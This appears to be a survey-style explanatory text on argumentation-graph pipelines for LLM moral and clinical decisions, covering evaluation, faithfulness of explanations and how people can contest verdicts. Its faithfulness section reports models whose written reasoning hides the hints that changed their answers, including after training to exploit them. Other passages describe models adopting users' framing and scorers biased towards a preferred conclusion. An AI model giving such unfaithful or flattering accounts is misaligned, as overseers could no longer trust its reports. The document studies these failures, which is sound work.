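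Arguments help most when the model is uncertain, but this finding may not carry over to hard moral cases, where models are often uncertain for a different reason. When a model is uncertain who won a debate, it lacks information about an event that has already happened, and a good argument can point to evidence it had overlooked. When it is uncertain whether to put the man's health or his autonomy first, it may already have all the relevant facts. Arguments can still help by suggesting an option such as telling the doctor, but if they only move R from 0.49 to 0.51, nobody can tell whether the change corrected an error or introduced one.

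The root's score probably matters in ethics too, because its importance follows from the formula as well as from the experiments. A neutral root usually lowered accuracy on factual questions, but in ethics there is no way to measure how much it worsens decisions, if at all.

### What could count as success

Without an answer key, a developer has to decide what counts as a good result before testing for it. The main candidates are agreement with a panel of people, consistency, and the quality of the reasons.

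#### Agreement with a panel

The most obvious test is to have people judge the same cases and count how often the pipeline agrees with them. This works well for clear cases, such as the 587 scenarios in the MoralChoice benchmark that have a clearly preferable action. A pipeline that often got these wrong would be unfit for use, but one that gets them right may still do badly on harder cases. MoralChoice has another 680 scenarios that are deliberately ambiguous, and the case of the man and his daughter would fit better among those.

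Panel members disagree on ambiguous cases. Suppose six of ten would keep the man's secret and four would tell his daughter. If the developer treats the majority view as the right answer, a pipeline that chooses to keep the secret is scored as fully correct, even though four members think that choice is wrong. The majority label removes the disagreement that Bench-Capon's audiences are meant to represent.

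A better version would ask each member to rank health and autonomy before giving a verdict, then compare that verdict with the framework's verdict for the same ranking. With the correct value labels, both rankings lead to silence in the framework. If a member who puts health first would still tell the daughter, either the semantics doesn't capture how people reason or the member knows of an argument that isn't in the graph. Asking members for their reasons as well as their verdicts would help show which explanation is right.

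The panel should also judge the case before seeing the graph. Otherwise, its members may agree with the pipeline's verdict only because the graph omits E. The pipeline can also match the panel's verdict by accident. If it omitted E but overrated C, it would recommend keeping the secret, as the panel wanted, but the same errors could produce a wrong verdict in the next case.

#### Consistency

A developer can measure consistency without deciding which answer is right, by rewording the case or changing the order of the options and checking whether the verdict stays the same. The semantics always gives the same output for the same graph, so the test has to include the writing and scoring of the arguments.

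A system can easily be consistent without judging well. An assistant that always keeps secrets is consistent, and so is a pipeline that omits E every time. The training by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, described earlier, more than halved the effect of option order on moral verdicts, while other measures of judgment stayed flat or got worse. They also tried a much simpler method, showing the untrained model four worked examples. With carefully chosen examples, changing the order altered 2.1% of verdicts on ambiguous scenarios, compared with 14.3% without examples. Even arbitrary examples reduced this to 4.3%. With the carefully chosen examples, the model also sided less often with whoever was telling the story, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of advice posts, up from 5.2%, and declared 32 of the 587 clear scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

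After training, the model gave steadier moral verdicts but was less consistent when comparing the quality of two arguments. It left 47.3% of pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%, mostly because its preference depended on which argument came first. The scorer in an argumentation pipeline has to judge arguments, so testing only final verdicts could give a misleading impression of how reliable its scores would be.

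The developer therefore learns more from inconsistency than from consistency. If the assistant tells the daughter when the case mentions her first but keeps quiet when it mentions the man first, it has a fault, whichever verdict is better. Consistent decisions show only that this particular fault is absent.

#### Quality of the reasons

A third approach is to accept any verdict that a model can defend. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested nine models this way on 200 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. The test has four steps:

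1. The model gives a verdict, and the researchers record both the reasoning that came before it and the justification that goes with it.
2. A judge model identifies the argument scheme used in each text and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the scenario.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate whether the claims in the answers are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether together they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion.

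Most defences passed, but the judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of ratings, nearly always because the grounds were insufficient. The judges agreed on whether there was a failure 89.6% of the time, and people resolved their disagreements. The test also identified 144 ratings in which a model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument.

This method could detect a missing E, because if a model decided to tell the daughter without considering the doctor, a critical question about alternatives would challenge that decision.

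But a good answer can lower the score. Henselmans and colleagues found that weak ratings were associated with hedging, such as frequent use of "might" and "could", but not with short answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of ratings and GPT-5.4 in 1.0%, mostly by narrowing a claim under questioning rather than giving it up. In the case, a judge might ask whether silence would still be right if the man were in immediate danger. "Probably not, and then the assistant should call for help" is a sensible reply, but the judges might mark it down because it qualifies the original position. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion. Two of the nine models also served as judges. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worst overall, so it evidently didn't benefit much from judging.

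Another objection is that the test can reject incoherent reasons but can't choose between decisions. By design, arguments from consequences and arguments from duty can both score highly, so a model's arguments for telling the daughter might score as well as its arguments for silence. The test would also reward the wrong part of a pipeline, because the generator would produce the answers to the critical questions. Fluent answers could justify a verdict that the semantics had reached from bad scores.

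Having models judge the quality of arguments also risks rewarding them for sounding decisive. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model on its own preferences between arguments, the reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other linguistic feature, and the model learned to use them much more often.

#### Testing only what the formal step changes

A narrower test would avoid some of these problems. Han and colleagues could count the cases in which the arguments changed Perplexity Decider's verdict, which needs no answer key. A developer could run a set of moral dilemmas twice, once by asking the model directly and once through the pipeline, and select the ones where the verdicts differ. People who don't know which method produced which verdict could then read each case, both verdicts and the arguments, and say which decision they would rather defend to the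 person it affects.

This would measure only what the formal step adds to the model, not whether the decisions are right. The readers might still disagree or share the model's blind spots. But the changed cases would probably be few enough for them to examine closely. If most of the changes came from a missing argument or a mistaken score, as when the assistant tells the daughter because no argument mentioned the doctor, careful readers would have a fair chance of noticing.

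## What it means for an explanation to be faithful by construction

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced a decision, not just reasons that sound plausible. The formal step improves accuracy only a little, if at all, so faithfulness is a large part of the case for using it.

### The claim

Freedman and colleagues compare ArgLLM's graph to a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of simple questions. The questions a case passes through are the real reason for the tree's output, because the tree computes nothing else. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes its verdicts as faithful "by construction" in the same sense. The whole process has three steps:

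$$\text{case} \;\xrightarrow{\text{language model}}\; \text{graph with scores} \;\xrightarrow{\text{semantics}}\; \sigma(R) \;\xrightarrow{\text{threshold}}\; \text{verdict}.$$

The claim of faithfulness covers the second and third steps. Once the graph contains H at 0.8, C at 0.7 and E at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives R a strength of 0.35, and the assistant has to keep the man's secret. If the daughter pays for the assistant, that fact can't affect the verdict unless it changes an argument, an arrow or a score.

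The graph fully explains a verdict only together with the formula and the threshold. With E at 0.25, the same graph gives the verdict to stay silent under DF-QuAD and to tell the daughter under quadratic energy. The explanation is also complete only if a program computes the verdict from the graph. In Qlt-Arg, a language model receives the accepted arguments and then produces the verdict, so the graph is only one influence on it.

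A QBAF explains somewhat less than the comparison with a decision tree suggests. A reader can work out what a tree would do with a different patient because it starts from facts about the case, such as the patient's age, but a QBAF starts from scores that a model gave for this case alone. If the man had stopped taking insulin instead of blood-pressure drugs, nobody could use the old graph to predict the verdict, because the model would write a new graph.

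### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to show how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that an expert favours a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

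*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found higher rates of acknowledgment. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of hints that the model had previously given the same answer. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that a user reads.

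Newer models have the same problem in their final answers. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but in at most one of four attempts when it didn't. Nine of the models named between 1% and 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55% of them, but it also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50.

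Written explanations are still informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had observer models predict how 18 other models would answer slightly altered cases, with and without seeing each model's explanation of its original answer. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the observers' errors, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction.

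One of the misleading explanations concerned a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

#### Moral explanations

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Judge models sorted the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% for people. The average stage varied only from 5.28 for the dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

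Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave lofty justifications for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". For most models, though, reasons and choices broadly matched.

This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint experiments. Kohlberg's stages classify a person's reasons, and people can defend either side of a dilemma at any stage, so it isn't clear what makes a choice "lower-stage". Kasat and colleagues also didn't test whether changing a reason changed the choice. Their results do suggest that the tone of a moral explanation reveals little about how the model decided, since nearly every model uses the same elevated language for every dilemma.

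### Where the guarantee stops

The graph shows how the scores led to the verdict, but not why the model wrote H or gave C a score of 0.7. If the model is already biased towards telling the daughter, it might score H at 0.9, C at 0.55 and E at 0.35, none of which looks unreasonable. E then reduces H to 0.585, R ends at about 0.52, and the assistant tells her.

A language model that favours a conclusion may rate the arguments for it as stronger, even without any deception. The graph is still a faithful explanation of the verdict computed from those scores. But the model's preference produced the scores, so a full explanation of the decision would have to include that preference.

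At depth 1, ArgLLM's scoring prompt includes the claim alongside each argument. Ng and colleagues also give MArgE's scorer the claim, and ask it to rate how persuasive each argument is. A scorer can therefore assess the claim before it rates any argument.

A model's preference can also affect the arguments it writes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Yet a judge model rated their arguments for the opposite view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

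An extreme score can settle the decision regardless of the rest of the graph. If the model gives C a score of 1, the attack on R has full strength under DF-QuAD, and no number of supporters can raise R above 0.5. Jin and colleagues exclude scores of exactly 0 and 1 from ARGORA for this reason, and average three ratings for each argument, covering relevance, evidence and logic. But a score of 0.99 for C would have nearly the same effect, since the supporters' combined strength would have to exceed 0.99 to raise R above 0.5.

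### Tests for a preference hidden in the scores

A developer can experiment on the scorer to look for such a preference, which nobody can detect by reading a single graph. Researchers have run parts of the following tests, but apparently never on a complete pipeline for moral decisions.

#### Swapping the texts

If a developer swaps the sentences of H and C but leaves the scores in place, R stays at 0.35 because the semantics doesn't use the text. This result confirms that the wording affects the verdict only through the arrows and scores, but it doesn't reveal a preference.

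To check whether the model is rating the side an argument supports instead of the argument itself, the developer should replace the texts of H and C and have the model score them again. H could become a weak reason for telling the daughter, such as that she usually answers her phone, and C an equally weak reason against. If the model scores H 0.6 and C 0.2, it probably favors telling her whatever the argument is.

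The closest published result is in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026). The models rated arguments that an earlier study had designed to be strong or weak cases for or against a policy. On drilling, only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small gave ratings that partly followed the intended strengths. On the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. This shows that something other than the intended strength influenced the ratings, but it doesn't show that the influence was a preference for one side.

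#### Changing an irrelevant detail

A developer could also change the daughter to a son, keep the arguments otherwise identical, and compare the scores. Because scores vary anyway, one comparison isn't enough. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.11, about what paraphrasing produced in untrained Qwen3-8B, the difference between two averages of 20 scores has a standard error of

$$0.11 \times \sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.035.$$

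The developer could then detect a difference of about 0.07 or more. If the model also rewrote the arguments for the son, the comparison would test the generator as well as the scorer.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs described by four attributes. In some versions, one attribute was plainly irrelevant, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. When the models scored how decisive each attribute was, they scored the irrelevant one highest only about 1% of the time.

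That is reassuring, but label borders would influence few models' decisions. The dilemma with the men and women is a harder test, because the detail might influence a model's decision without appearing in its explanation.

An argument's length and position in a debate shouldn't matter much either. But when Sanayei and colleagues used a plain prompt, the models' rankings matched the formal ones less well for longer arguments, and the match varied with position. Worked examples in the prompt reduced both effects.

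#### Comparing the scores with the model's choices

The third test is to ask the model directly whether the assistant should tell the daughter, and compare its answer with the verdict from its scores. Agreement alone proves little, because good reasons could lead to both. The agreement is suspicious if the scores still favour the model's direct answer after the developer has replaced the arguments with weak ones.

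On factual claims, the scores can lead to a different verdict from the model's direct answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on medical claims was 11 points lower when ArgLLM used GPT-4o's scores with a neutral root than when GPT-4o answered directly, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 11% of those claims.

Freedman and Toni compared scores with choices in more detail. They gave models 400 training problems, each a choice between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. They estimated from the choices how much weight the model gave each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. They then asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, and added up the scores for each side as a simple semantics would.

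In 76.7% of cases, the scores led to the choice that the weights predicted. But the highest-scoring attribute was the main driver of that choice, according to the weights, in only 61.3% of cases. Asking the model which attribute mattered most did about as well, at 61.0%. The results for the scores ranged from 31.7% for GPT-5-nano on software to 82.5% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policies.

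Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimated weights, which are only a reconstruction. Still, the experiment suggests that separate scores can reproduce a model's choices fairly well while poorly reflecting what drove them. In the case of the man and his daughter, a model might give C the highest score even though its choice would depend mainly on E.

### Whether a summary stays faithful

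A person can read all of a graph that has three arguments. Dejl and colleagues limit graphs in ArgLLM-App to a depth of two levels to avoid overloading users, but each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a graph can still contain 72 arguments below the root. Freedman and colleagues suggest summarizing large graphs so that people can check only the most significant parts.

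#### Attributing the verdict to single arguments

One kind of summary gives each argument a number for its effect on the root. There are several ways to calculate it:

- Removal deletes the argument and measures how much the root changes.
- The gradient measures how fast the root changes as the argument's base score rises.
- The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could be added.

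These are the results for the case under DF-QuAD. A positive number favours telling the daughter.

| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value | Does deleting it reverse the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.30 | no |
| C | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.35 | yes |
| E | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 | yes |

All the numbers are correct, but E is the second most important argument by gradient and the least important by Shapley value. The Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to −0.15, exactly the root's change from 0.50 to 0.35. But a reader who relied on them might skip E, even though without E the assistant would tell the daughter.

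Attributions to single arguments also mislead when each of several reasons is enough for the verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which is about explanations of denied requests, points out that no single reason is necessary in such cases. Suppose the assistant's contract also forbids giving health information to relatives, and this second attack on R scores 0.7. Deleting either attack leaves the verdict unchanged, so a test that checks whether each single deletion reverses it would suggest that neither attack matters. Deleting both would raise R to 0.70, and the assistant would tell the daughter.

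#### Counterfactual changes

Another kind of summary describes a change that would reverse the verdict. Kampik and colleagues, for example, look for the smallest total change in the scores that would do this. They let the user choose which scores may change, and for some choices no such change exists.

For larger graphs, the program uses a search that often succeeds on small layered graphs but isn't guaranteed to find a solution. When it fails, the user may not know whether the verdict is secure or the search missed a solution. The smallest change may also not be the most plausible. Under DF-QuAD, the smallest change in this case is to lower C's score to just below 0.40, but a user might have more reason to doubt E's.

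A more informative summary would state which arguments' scores are enough to settle the verdict, regardless of the other scores. In this case, C at 0.7 and E at 0.5 are enough for silence under DF-QuAD, whatever H's score. A reader can rely on this summary alone, provided the list of arguments and the arrows don't change.

All these summaries are faithful in the sense that a program calculates them from the graph, but each leaves something out. A summary that a language model writes in prose lacks even this guarantee, because the model may omit E or give it too little weight.

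### The reply that people can check the parts

Defenders of these systems can accept that the model's reasons for its scores are hidden, but reply that the hidden part is now confined to short statements and numbers, which people can check one at a time. This is an improvement over a long reasoning trace. In Young's experiment, the median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) across models, and a trace might still omit what had changed the answer. In the case, a reader has three sentences, three arrows and three scores to check, and any hidden influence must have acted through one of these or through an omission.

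The reply works better for the sentences than for the scores. A doctor can say whether a phone call would protect the man, and his family can confirm that he asked for silence. But Freedman and colleagues themselves expect people to disagree widely about how strong an argument is, so a reviewer who sees C at 0.55 has no obvious way to tell whether the model's preference lowered it from 0.7.

Counterfactuals make the scores somewhat easier to check, although the numbers still have no everyday meaning. The reviewer only has to decide whether C deserves less than 0.40 given the other two scores, rather than whether it deserves exactly 0.7.

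How well people do this is largely unknown. Freedman and colleagues left human evaluations of ArgLLM to future work, and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* does the same with the question of whether its explanations help people make decisions. A useful experiment would bias a score or remove an argument in some graphs and measure how often readers notice, compared with readers who see the model's written reasoning for the same decision.

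## How a person can contest a decision and what is guaranteed to change

A decision is contestable if a person can challenge part of its basis and have the decision recomputed to reflect the challenge. In an argument graph, the person can edit the argument or score they disagree with, and a program then applies the semantics again. For some kinds of edit, researchers have proved in which direction the result can change.

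### What contesting involves

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that most AI systems are static, because they produce an output, sometimes with an explanation, but cannot take an objection into account. For a decision to be contestable, the system must explain it, the person must give grounds for objecting, the two must be able to communicate, and the system must be able to correct whatever the person successfully challenges.

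Their main example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment and counts anyone with a career break as not continuously employed. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal itself or to how the rule treats parental leave in her case. A regulator could object to the rule as it applies to everyone. An explanation that showed the rule would help the applicant more than one that only listed "career breaks" as the deciding factor, because she could see how the bank treats people who take leave.

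The case of the man and his daughter has the same three levels. He could object to the assistant telling her, a nurse could object that the graph leaves out his doctor, and the care provider could object that the assistant undervalues autonomy in every case.

Leofante and colleagues favour argumentation because one graph can contain the explanation, the objection and the revised decision. They cite earlier work on each part, but acknowledge that combining the parts would take considerable engineering. They show that argumentation is well suited to contesting decisions, but not that it is needed, as their title claims, because people can also edit and rerun a short list of rules or a decision tree.

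They also want a system to assess the grounds for an objection and correct the issues that a person *successfully* raises. ArgLLM instead recomputes the verdict from whatever the user enters, whether or not the objection is a good one.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't require the machine to recompute anything, so the organisation would probably comply if a staff member properly considered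 the objection and then upheld the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system used for one of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives them no separate right to have the decision changed.

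Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so anyone relying on either article should check the current text and dates.

If the assistant told the daughter without any human involvement, the man could plausibly invoke Article 22, because revealing his medical information may well count as a significant effect. It is less clear that a home-care assistant is on the AI Act's list.

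A legal right and an explanation may not be enough for a person to contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that contesting is harder when a human has the final say, because the person contesting the decision also needs to understand how that human used the machine's recommendation. This would apply if a care manager read the graph and then decided.

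*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that most disputes about algorithmic decisions end in negotiation and never reach a court. The person's success then depends on showing that the decision violates principles the organisation itself accepts. The paper distinguishes four levels of contestability and concludes that explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the lowest two. Other evidence, such as disagreement between models about the case, can support stronger challenges. The man might therefore achieve more by showing that the assistant reaches a different verdict each time it builds the graph than by studying any one graph.

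### Two properties of DF-QuAD

Freedman and colleagues define two contestability properties for trees, where every argument counts either for the root or against it.

The first property, base score contestability, covers a change to one score. Suppose a person raises the base score of an argument $b$ and leaves everything else alone. If $\sigma$ is the root's final strength before the change and $\sigma'$ its final strength afterwards, then

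$$\sigma' \ge \sigma \ \text{ if } b \text{ counts for the root}, \qquad \sigma' \le \sigma \ \text{ if } b \text{ counts against it}.$$

Lowering a score has the opposite effect. The second property, argument relation contestability, provides the same guarantee when a person adds a new argument with a single arrow to an existing one.

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. The first property depends on the same two facts as the shortcut for finding the stability radius. Strengthening an argument can change its target's strength in only one direction, and a tree has only one path from each argument to the root. Each attack on that path reverses the direction of the change, and each support preserves it.

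The second property follows from the first, because a missing argument is equivalent to one with a score of 0, so adding it is the same as raising its score from 0. The same reasoning applies when a person corrects a wrong arrow. Changing an attack on R into a support removes something that counted against R and adds something that counts for it, and neither step can lower R.

#### When an edit has no effect

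The inequalities also hold when nothing changes. If C scored 1, another attack on R would have no effect under DF-QuAD. If E scored 1, H would end at 0 whatever its base score, so nobody could contest the verdict by raising that base score.

Freedman and colleagues also state strong versions of both properties, in which the root's strength has to change, and say that quadratic energy satisfies them. The only exception they make is for a root whose strength is already 1, but the strong versions fail in other cases too. A root with a base score of 0 and one attacker stays at 0 however many attackers a person adds, and a new argument with a score of 0 never changes anything.

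The strict version holds for quadratic energy if every argument with attackers or supporters has a base score strictly between 0 and 1, and any new argument has a score above 0. Arguments without attackers or supporters can score exactly 1. DF-QuAD also gives strict changes if all the scores are strictly between 0 and 1. So the practical difference is that quadratic energy still responds to edits when a scorer returns 100% for an argument like C.

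### Contesting the case

Suppose the model has left out E, so the assistant is about to tell the daughter. A nurse looks at the graph, sees that nobody has considered the man's doctor, and adds E as an attack on H with a score of 0.5. R falls from 0.55 to 0.35, so the assistant doesn't tell the daughter.

Suppose the graph is complete, but a relative thinks it gives the man's request too much weight and lowers C from 0.7 to 0.5. H still ends at 0.40, so R rises from 0.35 to $0.5 + (0.40 - 0.50)/2 = 0.45$. R moves in the guaranteed direction, but the verdict stays the same.

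The table lists three more contests. The man might raise the score of his own request, and his doctor might lower E to 0.2 because a phone call would probably achieve little.

| Contest | R under DF-QuAD | R under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse adds E to the graph without it | 0.55 to 0.35, reversed | 0.505 to 0.498, reversed |
| Man raises C to 0.9 in the graph without E | 0.55 to 0.45, reversed | 0.505 to 0.495, reversed |
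| Relative lowers C to 0.5 in the full graph | 0.35 to 0.45, unchanged verdict | 0.498 to 0.510, reversed |
| Doctor lowers E to 0.2 in the full graph | 0.35 to 0.47, unchanged verdict | 0.498 to 0.502, reversed |
| Relative and doctor both make their changes | 0.35 to 0.57, reversed | 0.498 to 0.534, reversed |

Every change is in the direction that the properties guarantee, but whether it changes the verdict depends on the semantics. The relative's objection changes the verdict under quadratic energy but not under DF-QuAD. Under DF-QuAD, two objections that don't change the verdict separately can change it together, so a system that tested objections one at a time and discarded those that left the verdict unchanged would miss such pairs.

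The nurse's success depends on the argument's score as well as its content. If the nurse could write E but not set its score, and the model scored it 0.1, R would fall to 0.51 and the assistant would still tell the daughter. If a developer lets people add arguments but has the model score them, the model's scores determine how much each objection counts.

The proofs apply only to scored trees, so they don't cover a graph in which E attacks both H and C. In the value-based version, where H and C attack each other, adding E still reverses the verdict for an audience that ranks health first, but that result comes from working out this particular graph, not from the proofs.

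### Working back from the verdict

People who contest a decision usually know what outcome they want and may ask what would have to change to get it. Finding inputs that would produce a given result is an inverse problem. Kampik and colleagues study this problem for base scores. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, study it for the weights on the arrows.

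In an edge-weighted framework, every arrow has a weight between 0 and 1. The program multiplies an argument's strength by the weight of its arrow before combining it with the other arguments on the same side. If all the weights are 1, the result is an ordinary QBAF. Yin and colleagues interpret a base score as prior belief in an argument and a weight as its relevance to the discussion. In their example of a film recommender, the base score for a claim such as "the acting is good" might come from reviews, while the weight is how much the user cares about acting.

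This separates the two readings of C's score in the graph, with a base score of 1 for credence and a weight of 0.7 for importance. R is still 0.35, but a person who objects can now say which of the two numbers is wrong. The relative would change only the weight.

#### Which verdicts are possible

Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding new weights that give the root a desired strength, without changing the arguments or their base scores. Their earlier preprint, *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), shows when a solution exists. The root is strongest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It is weakest when the attacks on it have a weight of 1, its supports have a weight of 0, and its attackers are as strong as possible. If the semantics is continuous, every strength between these extremes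 is possible.

With the original base scores, changing the weights can move the final score in this case from 0.15 to 0.90 under DF-QuAD, and from about 0.34 to 0.70 under quadratic energy. Both ranges include 0.5, so a person who may change any weight can get either verdict from the same three arguments. That some weights produce a verdict is therefore no reason to accept it.

#### Finding the change

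To find suitable weights, Yin and colleagues calculate how quickly the root's strength changes as each weight increases. In the case, with all weights at 1 and DF-QuAD, these rates are +0.20 for the arrow from H, −0.35 for the arrow from C and −0.20 for the arrow from E. The algorithm changes all the weights at once in proportion to these rates, keeps them between 0 and 1, recalculates, and repeats until the root is close enough to the target.

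H's weight is already 1 and can't be increased, so the method raises R to 0.5 by lowering C's weight to about 0.68 and E's to about 0.82. Lowering both slightly further makes the assistant tell the daughter. Lowering only one weight would also work, but C's would have to fall below 0.57 or E's below 0.25.

The preprint tested the algorithm on random graphs, some resembling recommender systems and others resembling small neural networks. The algorithm found suitable weights every time, occasionally after restarting, and took less than 13 seconds on average even for the densest graphs. The researchers had chosen targets they knew were attainable, so the tests show that the search works, but they provide no evidence about whether people would find the new weights reasonable.

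In the case, the relative might think that the man's request counts for too much but have no view on E. The algorithm would lower E's weight anyway, because this helps reach the target. Kampik and colleagues' method avoids this by letting the user specify which base scores may change. A developer could restrict the weights in the same way, so the relative could change only C's.

Both methods may be better used to tell a person what they would have to defend. The relative would learn that C's weight has to be below 0.57, and could then decide whether they believe it is.

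### Corrections that affect later cases

When the nurse adds E, the change affects only this man's graph. If another patient makes the same request, the model writes a new graph and may leave E out again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* addresses this problem with ArgEval, a system that builds a general graph for each possible decision and reuses it, so a correction can also improve later decisions.

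#### How ArgEval works

ArgEval starts from policy documents. In the experiment, these were four clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read them in 67 chunks and listed 179 treatments, which Dejl, Williams and Toni narrowed to nine common ones.

For each treatment, a model wrote arguments for and against recommending it, gave them base scores, and stated when each applies. It then turned these conditions into a form that a program can check, such as "the patient is at least 65". For each patient, the model only has to extract facts such as age and tumour location from a description. The program removes every argument whose condition isn't met, along with any arguments beneath it, and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

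One example is an 85-year-old man whose tumour is in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The general graph for surgery has two supporting arguments, which apply only if surgeons can remove the tumour safely. They can't, so the program removes both. Two attacks remain, with scores of 0.88 and 0.7 and a combined strength of 0.964. The root's score falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, so ArgEval doesn't recommend surgery.

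#### Accuracy and cost

The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 short patient descriptions, covering every combination of four ages, three genetic test results, five levels of general functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. Each description required a decision on nine treatments, for a total of 3,240 decisions. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

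The researchers compared ArgEval with two alternatives that also had the guidelines. In one, the model directly scored each treatment for each patient. The other was a version of ArgLLM that wrote a new graph for each patient and treatment. The table shows how often the scores matched the labels, with ranges where they tried several settings. The output tokens include the model's reasoning.

| System | Match, gpt-oss-20b | Match, Qwen3-30B | Output tokens, millions |
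|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| ArgLLM version | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, neutral root | 69.1–84.9% | 78.9–88.2% | 0.6–2.0 |
| ArgEval, scored root | 44.3–69.2% | 62.8–76.9% | 0.6–2.3 |

The best version of ArgEval had the highest match rate of any system, at 88.2%, but it was the best of 16 versions, and its lead over direct scoring was small. ArgEval's advantage in the amount of text generated is much clearer. Even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as direct scoring and less than an eighth as much as the ArgLLM version. These figures don't include compiling the list of treatments, which all the systems used.

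The match rate is lenient because the score ranges for the three labels overlap. A score between 0.5 and 1 matches "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and one between 0 and 0.5 matches "not recommended", so a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three. The researchers also measured how well each system ranked the treatments, and the best versions of ArgEval were again close to the alternatives.

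ArgEval is much more sensitive to its settings than the other systems. Scoring the root lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, although it had helped ArgLLM with factual claims. This is probably because the model scores a treatment before it has any information about the patient, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for a particular person. Giving the model an argument scheme with critical questions helped in some configurations and hurt in others. A poor argument in a general graph affects every patient who meets its condition, so it does more damage in ArgEval than it would in ArgLLM.

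#### Two corrections made for one patient

The researchers then contested the recommendations for the 85-year-old patient. They chose a version of ArgEval with moderate results, which had matched 80.1% of the labels. It correctly ranked a short course of radiotherapy first, but it gave surgery and a longer course of radiotherapy a score of 0.51 each, slightly higher than the score it gave a more suitable drug.

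For surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the model hadn't applied them to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers added this connection to the descriptions of two of the facts that the model has to extract, and the score for surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

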